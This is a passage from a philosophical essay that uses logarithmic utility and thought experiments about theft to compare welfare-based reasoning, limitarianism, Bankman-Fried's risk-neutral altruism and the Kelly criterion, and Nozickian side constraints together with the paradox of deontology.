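*U* = ln *w* + α · (ln *v*₁ + ln *v*₂ + … + ln *v*ₙ)

Here *w* is her wealth, and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the fortunes of the other people her choice affects. If α is 0, she cares only about herself, and if it is 1, she counts a unit of anyone's utility as much as a unit of her own. The logarithms in this formula measure benefit rather than preference, so we can compare them between people. The formula can describe her whether she suffers at the thought of the villagers' loss or simply takes it into account, which is roughly the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy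 and commitment.

Offer 4 takes her from $1 million to $11 million, which adds ln 11, or 2.398, to her own utility. Each villager drops from $11,000 to $1,000 and loses the same 2.398. With 1,000 villagers the total loss is 2,398, so even a very slight concern for strangers (any α above 1/1,000) is enough to make her refuse.

In offer 5, the billionaire drops from $1 billion to $990 million and loses about 0.01 units of utility. The agent's gain is 239 times his loss, so she takes the money even if she weighs his welfare equally with her own.

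Both verdicts depend on how fast marginal utility falls, which *g* measures. The table gives the weight above which she refuses.

| Curve | Offer 4 (villagers) | Offer 5 (billionaire) |
|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0, every dollar counts the same | 1 | 1 |
| *g* = 1, logarithmic | 1/1,000 | 239 |
| *g* = 2 | 1/1,000,000 | 90,000 |

Diminishing marginal utility explains a great deal about why she leaves the villagers alone once she applies it to their money, though it couldn't explain this when it applied only to her own.

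Concern for people's welfare protects them less well against small thefts because the protection depends on how much they lose. Suppose α is 1/500, twice the weight needed for her to refuse offer 4. If she can choose how much to take, she does best by taking $3,000 from each villager. She would want at least a dollar from them until α reached about 1/91, the ratio of a villager's wealth to hers. Above that weight, she would start giving them money, because she would value a villager having a dollar more than having it herself. Most people with $1 million presumably neither steal small sums from the poor nor give money to everyone poorer than themselves. If some villagers have more than others, no single weight produces both kinds of restraint.

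The billionaire is worse off if she cares about the villagers too. Giving $10 million of his money to them, $10,000 each, raises their total utility by about 647 and lowers his by 0.01. If she gives other people's welfare full weight, she has a strong reason to rob him even if she keeps nothing. The formula does not account for any right he may have to his money.

If a gain harms no one else, concern for others gives her no reason to refuse it and can make her want it more. At full weight, she would share her $1 million with the villagers until everyone had about $12,000. The gift in offer 1 would raise that to about $22,000 each, adding 607 to her utility, compared with 2.398 if she cared only about herself. The woman with $10 million turned down offer 2, in which the decade of work would lower her utility by 1. If she could give the pay to the villagers, she would accept the offer once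 α was above 1/647.

### A ceiling on what one keeps

Few people would keep only $12,000. Limitarianism, the view that there is a moral ceiling on wealth, is much less demanding. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, its main defender, restates it in *Why Limitarianism?* (2023). She intends it for the world as it is, with its poverty, climate change and political donations. She would see no need for a ceiling if nobody lacked anything and money couldn't buy influence, and she doesn't think it unjust if the only survivor of a nuclear war is a billionaire.

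Ingrid Robeyns's article "The Case for Capping Wealth at $10 Million" appeared in *The Nation* in January 2024. Under that cap, the woman in the five offers could keep $9 million of the gift.

One of Robeyns's two main arguments is that surplus money should go to meeting urgent needs if it could meet them. Money is surplus when it lies above what she calls the riches line, the level of wealth past which more money no longer helps a person flourish. In her example, the poor have 10 units of wealth, the middle class 30 and the rich 60. Escaping poverty takes 20 units, and flourishing fully takes 50. Someone who only wanted to end poverty could raise the missing ten units by taking five from the middle class and five from the rich. Robeyns would take all ten from the rich, who would still have the 50 units they need to flourish fully. She expects that in reality the surplus wouldn't cover every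 urgent need, so the middle class would have to contribute too.

The riches line resembles a satiation point, and surveys of the wealthy give little support for one. Robeyns can reply that by "flourishing" she means a public standard for designing institutions, and that citizens may decide to count further gains to the very rich as zero. But if the rich do benefit, the money isn't wasted on them, and the ceiling is justified because other people need it more. The philosopher Dick Timmer suggests that limitarians should make this argument. On the logarithmic curve, admitting that the rich benefit barely weakens their case, since moving $10 million from the billionaire to the villagers does over 60,000 times as much good as harm.

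Robeyns's other argument is that people with surplus wealth can use it to gain political power without giving up anything that matters to their own lives. On the logarithmic curve, someone with $100 billion who spends $100 million on a campaign loses as much utility as someone with $50,000 who gives $50. In an October 2026 interview with Revue Démocratie, a Belgian magazine, she describes how money becomes influence through campaign donations, lobbying and the ownership of news media.

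In California, for example, voters rejected a one-off 5 per cent tax on billionaires in November 2026. According to Share the World's Resources' *Yes, extreme wealth concentration is harmful* (2026), an open letter from Robeyns and 13 other professors, wealthy opponents spent 250 times as much on advertising as the tax's supporters. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin alone spent more than $100 million. Fifty-three per cent voted against the tax, so the advertising may have decided the result, but nobody knows how people would have voted without it.

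### Disputes over the ceiling

The philosopher Robert Huseby objects that the real threat to political equality is the gap between rich and poor, so a principle of equality would deal with it better. Robeyns replies that raising the incomes of the poor would do little to reduce billionaires' political influence. She also thinks strict equality of outcomes goes too far, because people who do dangerous or unpleasant work can deserve higher pay.

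Robeyns concedes that the two arguments may call for different ceilings. The riches line is a fixed sum, while a person's political influence depends on how much more money they have than others. *Limitarianism and relative thresholds* (2025), which is sympathetic to limitarianism, argues that a fixed ceiling based on flourishing doesn't fit the reasons Robeyns gives for having one.

Flanigan and Freiman (2022), in *Wealth Without Limits*, reject any ceiling on wealth. They argue that billionaires are usually better placed than public officials to help the poor, and that corporate leaders tend to be more accountable to their fellow citizens than officials are. If the first claim is true, it is a good reason not to hand surplus wealth to the state, but a weaker reason for billionaires to keep it, since they could give it to whichever charity they thought best. Flanigan and Freiman's case is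 stronger for wealth that does good while its owner holds it, for example by keeping a useful company running. Claassen and Robeyns (2024), in *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?*, discuss such companies.

A ceiling could also discourage people from working. *Limitarianism and its limits* (2025), written for a symposium on Robeyns's book in the *Journal of Global Ethics*, finds her case persuasive but her answer on incentives less so. It also notes that she doesn't discuss the pros and cons of a straight cap. In Offer 2, the effect on incentives depends on what people already have. With a cap of $10 million, a woman with $1 million gains 2.303 from the ten years' pay instead of 2.398, so her incentive hardly changes. A woman with $10 million gains nothing for herself and needs some other reason to work.

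In the 2025 lecture *Limitarianism and Capitalism*, Robeyns accepts that her view might require restricting the profit motive, but she denies that it amounts to communism, because a society could keep markets and private property. She treats the ceiling on wealth as an ideal to aim for, even if no society ever reaches it. The 2026 open letter proposes something weaker than a ceiling, an "extreme wealth line". Governments would use this counterpart to the poverty line to monitor how much wealth is concentrated enough to harm society, and they could publish that figure without capping anyone's fortune.

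*The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* gives a different reason for objecting to great wealth. It argues that by keeping far more than they need while others have too little, the rich express complete disregard for their fellow citizens' interests. This objection would apply even to a rich person who spent nothing on politics.

### Keeping and seeking

Robeyns would limit the personal wealth that people keep, which excludes what they have given to charity. A woman who earns $1 billion, keeps $5 million and gives away the rest would be below a $10 million ceiling, however ambitious she was. Someone who never wanted more than $20 million, but has that much and keeps it all, would be above the ceiling. Robeyns admits that the line between personal wealth and wealth held through an organisation still needs working out.

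Giving money away addresses the argument from unmet needs much better than the argument from political power, because a donor who keeps almost nothing can still buy influence. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would give away nearly all of a fortune worth tens of billions of dollars. He was also the second-largest public donor to Joe Biden's election campaign, according to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He also funded lobbying for pandemic preparedness. His aim may have been admirable, but he could pursue it in Washington with far more money than most citizens have.

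### Why an altruist may never have enough

Unlike someone who spends only on herself, an altruist can always turn to another person in need. Giving $10,000 to one villager adds 0.647 to his utility, and giving the same amount to each of a thousand villagers adds 647 in total. With $10 billion, a donor could help a million such people, and the last would benefit as much as the first. Although each recipient's marginal utility diminishes, the donor's returns hardly diminish until she runs out of people to help.

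Bankman-Fried drew this conclusion explicitly. "More good is more good," he told 80,000 Hours in April 2022. He estimated that he could give away at least $100 billion before he risked running out of good uses for it. His trading firm, Alameda Research, was already successful when he started FTX, which he thought had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. He went ahead because there was "no reason to stop at just doing well".

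His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, connected this to risk. He said a person would be mad to stake $10 billion of her own spending money on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, but that the same gamble is "not so crazy" for an altruist. If twice the money does twice the good, the altruist should be roughly risk-neutral.

Bankman-Fried had made the same argument on Twitter in December 2020. He imagined having $100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of winning 10,000 times whatever he staked. Someone with logarithmic utility would stake about $10,000. In the thread, which Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, discusses at length, he says that he would stake more like $50,000 because his utility function is "closer to linear". (If it were exactly linear, he would stake everything.)

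*A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) quotes his reason for the near-linearity, which is that the world's problems cost trillions of dollars to solve, so one person's money is a small addition to a huge total. If *W* is his wealth, maximising the average of ln(*W* + $1 trillion) is almost the same as maximising the average of *W*, as long as *W* is far below $1 trillion. An altruist can therefore believe that returns diminish and still be close to risk-neutral about her own fortune.

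### Double or nothing with the Earth

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a Benthamite, who wants the greatest total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried replied. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

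Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths couldn't interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know the offer was real. In the published transcript he never quite says yes, but he sets these doubts aside and accepts the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would leave nothing, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

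Each round multiplies the average number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, and leaves a 51 per cent chance of survival.

| Rounds | Average number of Earths | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

After 100 rounds, almost certainly nobody is alive, but the average outcome is about 7.2 times as good as the start, entirely because of the one case in which every round is won.

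A player who maximises the average also has no best time to stop. Playing another round always raises the average, but if she never stops, she is certain to lose everything. The immortal with his EverBetter Wine has the same problem, except that he can wait without risk, while she has a 49 per cent chance of losing everything in each round.

A person can agree that two Earths are twice as good as one and still refuse the game. Broome denies that people must value a gamble at its average benefit. Others may doubt that a new Earth makes up for the loss of this one, or think it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives without asking them.

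### The Kelly stake

Cowen's game forces the player to bet everything, but most gamblers can choose how much to stake. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes a bettor's money grow fastest over a long series of bets. Suppose she wins with probability *p* and stakes a fraction *f* of her money at even odds each time. A win multiplies her money by 1 + *f*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds, the logarithm of her wealth grows at an average rate per round of

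*p* · ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *p*/(1 + *f*) equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 51 per cent chance of winning, she should stake 2 per cent of her money, and with a 60 per cent chance she should stake 20 per cent.

With a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet, her money grows slowly. If she stakes 2 per cent each time, her median gain after 100 rounds is about 2 per cent and her average gain is about 4 per cent. If she stakes everything each time, her average gain is more than 600 per cent, but she will almost certainly end up with nothing.

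Constantin argues that Bankman-Fried misunderstood Kelly's rule by treating it as advice for people with logarithmic utility. The logarithm comes from the way repeated bets multiply, and she thinks the rule suits anyone who wants the most money in the long run. She is right that, after enough rounds, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly be ahead of someone who always stakes a different fraction.

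But an expected-value maximiser wants the highest average outcome, even if she will almost certainly end up behind. If she has a 51 per cent chance of winning and stakes a fraction *f* of her money each round, her average after *n* rounds is (1 + 0.02*f*)ⁿ times her starting money, which is highest when *f* is 1. So for any fixed number of rounds, she is right by her own standard to stake everything, despite the near-certainty of ruin. Constantin acknowledges this result but attributes it to outcomes with zero probability. One of her readers points out that such outcomes add nothing to an average. The chance of winning all 100 rounds of a 100-round game is tiny but positive, and the payoff is large enough to compensate. Constantin's stronger objection is that people shouldn't base their decisions on such remote possibilities. That is a reason to reject expected-value maximisation, but someone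 who accepts the rule can still follow it consistently.

Small stakes can be better even for an expected-value maximiser if there is a limit to the good that money can do. Suppose a donor needs 1,024 times her present money to wipe out a disease and has no use for more. Ten all-in bets give her a 1 in 840 chance of reaching that target. If she stakes a hundredth of her starting money each time, and continues until she reaches the target or goes broke, her chance is about 98 per cent. This would take about five million bets, so it is hardly practical, but it shows that the case for staking everything depends on having few chances to bet or unlimited uses for the winnings.

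### Large donors and other people's losses

Returns to charity do diminish in practice, and Constantin thinks this happens long before a donor has spent billions. Doubling a donation of a few thousand dollars may buy twice as many mosquito nets. But a donor with a billion dollars will have to fund many different projects, and if she chooses well, she funds the best ones first. An organisation's first employee also tends to matter more than its hundredth.

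How cautious this should make her depends on other donors. Suppose, as before, that the good a cause does grows with the logarithm of its total budget, and that a donor with $10 billion is considering staking it all on a double-or-nothing bet.

| Money the cause has from others | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|
| None | no chance below 100% is enough |
| $1 billion | 79% |
| $10 billion | 63% |
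| $50 billion | 54% |
| $1 trillion | 50.2% |

Bankman-Fried's trillion-dollar background puts him in the last row, where a 51 per cent chance is good enough. But he couldn't direct the rest of the world's spending, and he favoured particular causes. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, he was the largest single source of funds committed to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. On this model, a 51 per cent bet would make sense for him only if other people had about $240 billion for the same causes. The argument for risk neutrality is therefore much stronger for someone who gives $1,000 a year than it was for him.

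Other donors' wins can also offset a small donor's losses. Suppose 1,000 small donors each stake all their donations on five double-or-nothing bets in a row, independently of one another, with a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet. About 35 would end up with 32 times their money and the rest would have nothing, but together they would probably have slightly more to give than before. If they all made the same five bets, they would have a 96.5 per cent chance of losing everything. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bankman-Fried partly agreed that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful, and perhaps among the least successful too. Anyone who judges the strategy by its surviving billionaires will overestimate how well it works.

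A ruined financier may also leave other people worse off than if he had never started. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* that Bankman-Fried's estimated worth had fallen from about $15 billion to below zero in two or three days. Aaronson would have urged him to prefer $1 billion in hand to an even chance of $15 billion, because losing could leave his customers, his employees and the whole effective altruism movement with "less than nothing". Such harm matters even to a risk-neutral altruist. If she had a 51 per cent chance of doubling her stake and a 49 per cent chance of losing it, she should refuse the bet if losing would also cost other people more than about 4 per cent of the stake.

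Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* that Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers. Haghani and White think his attitude to risk may explain FTX's collapse better than anything else. Their evidence is mainly his public statements, and it is hard to tell how closely he followed them in private. Founding FTX is poor evidence either way because, as Constantin notes, an ordinary cautious person would also start a company with a 20 per cent chance of earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

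Aaronson, like Haghani and White, separates the fraud from the question of risk. Haghani and White write that nothing in their discussion justifies fraud or the misuse of clients' money. Aaronson thinks it was good to make billions to give away, but he condemns lying to customers and raiding their deposits. Neither judgement depends on whether the bets had a positive expected value.

Someone who cares only about total welfare has to weigh a theft's expected benefits against its harms. Suppose a dollar does ten times as much good for a charity's recipients as for an FTX customer. If she takes a dollar from the customer and bets it for the charity, double or nothing with a 51 per cent chance of winning, the expected benefit is 10.2 times the customer's loss. One reader of Aaronson's post replies that fraud is still wrong on utilitarian grounds, because it destroys trust and damages the causes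 the money was supposed to help. This argument is strong in the case of FTX, where the fraud came to light, but much weaker against the secret thefts in offers 4 and 5.

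## What do rights add to concern for welfare?

A theft that nobody discovers can't destroy trust, and the billionaire in offer 5 would hardly miss $10 million. Many people would still object that the money is his. The American philosopher Robert Nozick built a political theory on such objections in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he argues that a state should do no more than protect people's rights.

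Nozick points out that rights can enter a moral view in two ways. A person can treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimize the number of violations. Or she can treat rights as side constraints on how she pursues her goals, whatever they are. She then rules out every act that would violate the constraints and picks the remaining act that best advances her goals.

Robert Nozick calls the view that we should minimize rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which will kill people and burn part of a town unless the authorities punish somebody. Punishing a man they know to be innocent would violate his rights, but it would prevent far worse violations by the mob. Someone who only wants as few violations as possible should therefore punish him, but a side constraint against punishing innocent people would forbid it.

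The table compares these views with equal concern for everyone's welfare, using three reasons the woman might have for taking the billionaire's $10 million.

| What guides her | To keep it | To stop five thefts of the same size from other billionaires | To give it to the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's welfare, equally weighted | takes it | takes it | takes it |
| As few violations of rights as possible | refuses | takes it | refuses |
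| A side constraint against theft | refuses | refuses | refuses |

Concern for welfare would lead the agent to refuse offer 5 only if she gave the billionaire's welfare an absurd weight, above 239 on the logarithmic curve. If she gave everyone that weight, and her only neighbour also had $1 million, she would give away all but about $8,000 of her fortune. A side constraint keeps her from robbing the billionaire without requiring her to give anyone anything. It also explains why someone might refuse to take even a dollar from a villager but feel no duty to give him one, which is hard to explain with welfare weights.

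The constraint protects the money only if it belongs to the billionaire, which for Nozick depends on how he got it. A person is entitled to what he acquired justly from nature, received in a just transfer, or got back after an injustice. If the billionaire made his fortune by fraud, he has no title to it, but the woman doesn't gain one, because the people he defrauded have a better claim. Nozick never states exactly which acquisitions and transfers are just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that he relies on readers' intuitions to fill this in.

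Nozick also wavers on whether payment can make up for a violation. Suppose the billionaire owns a painting that is worth $500,000 to him and $600,000 to a woman who takes it without asking. She leaves $500,000 in its place, so he is no worse off. In a chapter on risk and compensation, Nozick treats some rights as claims to be compensated for such a loss, which would make her act permissible. In discussing property, he holds that owners have the right to decide what happens to their things, so she may not take the painting at any price the billionaire hasn't agreed to. Only this stronger version fits Nozick's opening claim that people are inviolable.

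### The separateness of persons

People often accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, as when they go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later. A utilitarian might ask why society shouldn't likewise impose a loss on one person to bring larger gains to others. Nozick answers that society isn't a person who gets the benefit. There are only individuals, each with one life to lead, and one who is used for the others' sake gets nothing that makes up for his loss.

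Nagel (1981), in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, replies that people can weigh interests against each other without believing in a social entity. It is enough to believe, as most people do, that a benefit to ten people is better than the same benefit to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a utilitarian can reverse Nozick's comparison by starting from the principle that larger gains outweigh smaller losses, no matter who gains or loses, and treating the trip to the dentist as the special case in which one person does both.

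Offer 5 reveals another gap, which the encyclopedia also identifies. If Nozick is right that one person's gains can't outweigh another's losses, the villagers' gain of 647 units of utility can't outweigh the billionaire's loss of 0.01. That undermines the argument for robbing him to help them. But a woman who wants the money for herself never relied on that argument. To show that she may not take it, Nozick also needs to claim that imposing losses on people for someone else's benefit wrongs them. He asserts this, and many people find it convincing, but it doesn't follow from the fact that people lead separate lives.

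Nozick argued that morality contains side constraints, that a strong principle about the separateness of persons best explains them, and that this principle leads to a libertarian ban on aggression. Anyone who rejects the ban has to give up side constraints, explain them in some other way, or show that aggression is compatible with the principle. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, credits Nozick with a real advance in describing how constraints work, but objects that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". A person can agree that there are limits on what others may make him give up, and still think that a moderate tax to feed the hungry falls within them. This dispute hardly matters for the five offers, since nearly everyone who accepts any side constraints accepts one against theft for private gain.

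### The paradox of deontology

Nozick himself raised the best-known difficulty for side constraints. If violations of rights are so bad, it seems irrational not to minimise them. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, where deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The usual example is a woman who can prevent five murders only by committing one. Set out in steps, the argument is:

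1. Murder is wrong because it is so bad for a murder to happen.
2. Five murders are worse than one.
3. When nothing else is at stake, a person should bring about the less bad of two outcomes.
4. So the woman should commit the murder.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nozick had already rejected the assumptions behind this argument. He doesn't derive the wrongness of an act from the badness of its results, and he doesn't add up losses across different people. His position is therefore consistent, though that won't persuade anyone who finds those assumptions plausible. Chappell, in *Moral Goals vs. Side-Constraints* (2005), takes up the philosopher G. A. Cohen's question of why people who find rights violations horrendous shouldn't want fewer of them. Chappell thinks the death is what matters about a murder, and calls it "fetishistic" to put rights above that.

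The second premise is hard to reject. Frances Kamm, a philosopher who accepts side constraints, thinks that a rescuer who can save either one person or five others from being murdered, without mistreating anybody, should save the five. If she is right, the number of people saved matters, and defenders of constraints have to explain why it doesn't settle the case in which saving the five requires committing a murder. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that earlier attempts failed because they did not clearly separate a puzzle about rationality from one about value. Even if it is rational not to minimise murders, it may still be unclear what is so valuable about people that it forbids killing one to save five.

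### Who does the killing, and what she aims at

A common reply is that each person has her own duties. The woman has a duty not to commit murder herself, which differs from a duty to minimize the number of murders. Johnson, in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, shows that this reply is incomplete. Suppose the woman has planted a bomb that will kill five people. She now regrets it, but can stop the bomb only by killing a sixth person. All the possible murders are hers, so a duty to commit as few murders as possible would require her to kill the sixth person. Kamm, who discusses the same kind of case, thinks she still may not. Johnson therefore makes the constraint relative to time as well as to the agent, so that it concerns what the woman does now rather than her lifetime total of murders.

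This also helps with an objection that Chappell takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose Ann and Bob are each on course to violate three people's rights, and each can prevent either one of their own violations or two of the other's. They commit two violations each if both prevent their own, but only one each if both help the other. A morality that required people to minimise their own violations would therefore be self-defeating if everyone followed it. A side constraint forbids Ann to violate rights but doesn't require her to minimise her own violations, so it leaves open whom she should help.

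Even so, why should the agent's own acts have this special place? A woman who let five people die to avoid doing harm herself would seem self-absorbed. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, answers that what matters is her relation to the people she would harm, so the focus is on them rather than on her record.

Nagel, despite his criticism of Nozick, defends constraints by looking at what an agent aims at. In his example, a driver has to get injured friends to hospital, and the only car belongs to a frightened old woman who has locked herself in her bathroom. He could make her give up the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. If he does, he aims at the child's pain, so if a gentle twist doesn't hurt enough, he has to twist harder. Even though his final goal is good, his actions are guided by something evil, when the badness of a thing should normally steer people away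 from it.

Otsuka, in *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, traces the thinking behind such constraints to St Paul's teaching that people should not do evil so that good may come of it. That teaching would condemn sending a worker to certain death to restore the broadcast of a World Cup match, even if a billion viewers enjoyed it enough to raise total happiness, and few people would disagree. The paradox of deontology is harder because the murder would prevent five other murders.

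Nagel's account does distinguish the woman who kills from the woman who fails to prevent killing, and it gives the right answer about the bomb, since killing the sixth person would mean aiming at a death now. It fits theft less well. A thief wants the billionaire's money, but she does not aim to make him poorer. If a bank error restored his balance the next day, she would still have everything she wanted. To condemn offer 5, Nagel would have to count the taking itself as the evil she aims at, and the condemnation would then depend on rights again.

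### Inviolability

Kamm's own reply starts with the victim. If it were permissible to kill one person to save five others from being murdered, everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may use in that way. Everyone has a higher status if such killing is forbidden. The five keep this status even when nobody saves them, because their murderers still wrong them. On this view, the constraint expresses each person's worth, which depends partly on what others may do to her and not only on what happens to her.

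The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that people could also take pride in being worth saving. A rule against killing one to save five makes each person less violable but also less "saveable", and it isn't obvious why being less violable should count for more. Kamm replies that a person's saveability depends on what others must give up for her alone, not on what they would do for a crowd that includes her. But numbers seem to affect inviolability too. If others may kill someone to save two people, she is surely less inviolable than if they may kill her only to save twenty.

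The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, raises a related doubt about the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If the distinction reflects something important, it should matter to the people who might be harmed, and he thinks it doesn't matter to them in the right way. The same test raises a problem for inviolability. Suppose six people know that an agent could kill one of them to stop murderers from killing the other five, but none of them knows whether they are the one or among the five. Each has a one-in-six chance of living if the agent respects the constraint and a five-in-six chance if she breaks it, so they might reasonably give up some status for the better odds.

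Kamm could answer that their wishes don't settle their status. She holds that people can't make themselves inviolable by choosing a rule, because whether they are inviolable depends on what they are. She suspects this status has to do with being rational, but admits she can't yet say what gives it to people. So her account makes sense of constraints for someone who already finds them plausible. Someone who thinks the woman may kill one to save five will also deny that people are inviolable in Kamm's sense, and the account gives him no independent reason to change his mind.

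In *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) summarises an argument from Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases* and thinks that deontologists have no plausible answer to it. The argument adapts a well-known case in which pushing one person off a bridge would stop a train from killing two others. Suppose A, B and C are hidden in suitcases, one on the bridge and two on the track, and nobody can tell which is which. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge raises each person's chance of survival from one in three to two in three, so it seems to be in everyone's interest. But if the agent opens it first and finds A inside, the deontological constraint forbids pushing A. It is odd that looking inside should make the act wrong, since she already knew that she would find somebody.

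Nozick's principle can avoid this problem, because it forbids sacrificing people only *without their consent*. If all three agreed in advance to the push, A has given permission. If nobody asked them, A has not consented, even though all three would have gained from agreeing. The principle doesn't settle whether A may change his mind once the case is open. If he may, the three can never make a bargain that all of them would want, but if he may not, the agent may push a man who is begging her to stop.

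### Morality as a relation between people

Korsgaard (1993) rejects the assumption behind the third premise. *The Reasons We Can Share* argues that philosophers who had abandoned utilitarianism still thought of morality as being about what people should bring about. Korsgaard thinks morality is about how people should relate to one another, and that its central case is people doing something together rather than one person doing something to another. She also objects to the term "side constraint" because it makes respect for people sound like a restriction on the pursuit of ends. She accepts that Nozick's account anticipates part of hers.

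On a view like this, an agent must be able to justify what she does to the person she does it to, with reasons they can both share. The secret thefts fail this test because neither the billionaire nor the villagers can agree to a plan that works only if they don't know about it. Nor can the woman justify the killing to her victim by telling him that his death will increase total welfare.

Consent can change whether it is permissible to kill one person to save others. In a famous case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor, Jim, shoots the other one himself. Korsgaard points out that the prisoners are begging Jim to accept, a detail she thinks readers overlook. Jim would then be acting with them, unlike a stranger who pushed someone off a bridge.

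Korsgaard dissolves the paradox more completely than Nagel or Kamm, because someone who never thought of murders as a quantity to reduce doesn't have to explain why she declines to reduce it. But her view has difficulty with Kamm's rescuer, who can save either one person or five without mistreating anyone. Korsgaard is sceptical about adding up what is good for different people, and without some form of addition it is hard to see why the rescuer should save the five, or what is wrong with tossing a coin.

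### From being free not to give to being free from theft

Many people who doubt that there are side constraints agree that morality can't require constant self-sacrifice. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends a personal prerogative, a permission not to sacrifice oneself for the best overall outcome. Under this prerogative, the woman may keep her $1 million, even though sharing it with the villagers would do far more good.

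Mack (2005), in *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights*, argues that anyone who accepts the prerogative must also accept restrictions on what others may do to the person who has it. If she may keep her money, but anyone who wants to help the villagers may take it from her, her permission is worth very little. The reasons for letting her lead her own life are also reasons to forbid others to force her to serve the general good. Mack presents this argument as the justification for side constraints that Nozick needed but didn't supply.

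The step works well for the case it addresses, in which a well-meaning thief robs one person to benefit others. It also adds a limit that a prerogative lacks, since permission for the woman to favour herself over the general good doesn't by itself rule out robbing the villagers. But the argument doesn't answer the paradox of why, if it is so important to leave people free to lead their own lives, she shouldn't interfere with one person's freedom to protect the freedom of five. Mack needs something like Korsgaard's view or Kamm's to explain why she should respect this freedom rather than promote it.

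### What should an onlooker hope for?

Chappell has since turned from what the agent should do to what an onlooker should want her to do when murdering one person would save five. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* summarises his paper on this question in the first issue of the journal *Free & Equal*. On what he calls the robust view, the onlooker should want her to respect the constraint against murder. On the quiet view, only the agent has a reason to respect it, and everyone else should hope that she breaks it.

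The robust view seems the more natural one. If people deserve respect because of what they are, bystanders should want them to receive it. Chappell argues that it leads to a contradiction, using four outcomes:

- *Five Killings*: the agent does nothing wrong, and five people die by murder.
- *One Killing to Prevent Five*: she murders one person, and the five live.
- *Failed Prevention*: she murders one person in order to save the five, but their murderers kill them anyway.
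- *Six Killings*: six people die by murder, with no attempt at rescue.

On the robust view, an onlooker may at least prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. Once the agent has murdered the one, the onlooker should care a great deal about whether the rescue succeeds, because five more lives depend on it. So One Killing to Prevent Five is better than Failed Prevention by more than the value of avoiding a single murder. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings. Together, these claims imply that the onlooker may prefer Five Killings to Six Killings by more than the value of avoiding a single murder, even though a single murder is the only difference between them.

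A defender of the robust view might deny that an onlooker's hopes form one ranking. Before the agent acts, the onlooker hopes that she won't kill. Afterwards, he hopes that the killing at least saves the five. Each hope makes sense when he has it, and perhaps nothing requires him to combine them. Chappell would count this reply as a serious problem for the view, since the reply gives up the idea that an ideal observer could rank the possible outcomes consistently.

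Chappell says in a follow-up, *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, that most of the deontologists who have responded to him prefer the quiet view, with Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. He finds the quiet view very odd, because its supporters should want other people to be consequentialists. A quiet deontologist wouldn't rob the billionaire to help the villagers, but she would be pleased to hear that someone else had. One reader replied that such a deontologist could still have good reason to defend rights in public, because violating them rarely turns out for the best. Chappell broadly agreed, but thought she should then be much friendlier towards consequentialists who support rights for the same reason.

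If Chappell is right, constraints are harder to see as a form of respect that everyone owes the victim, but they would still limit the agent's own pursuit of gain. A woman who holds the quiet view turns down offers 4 and 5 just as firmly as one who holds the robust view.

### Could self-interest be enough?

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive constraints without any moral premise by showing that people who accept them do better for themselves. Suppose two people agree on a joint venture. If both keep the agreement, each gains $2 million, and if both cheat, each gains $1 million. If only one cheats, the cheater gains $3 million and the other gets nothing. Each person gains $1 million more by cheating, whatever the other does. A "straightforward maximiser", who always takes the most profitable option, therefore cheats. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with people she expects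 to keep them, and cheats everyone else.

Whether constraint pays depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a cheat manages to exploit one of them. Their average gains, in millions of dollars, are

constrained: 1 + 0.5*p* − 0.5*q*

straightforward: 1 + *q*

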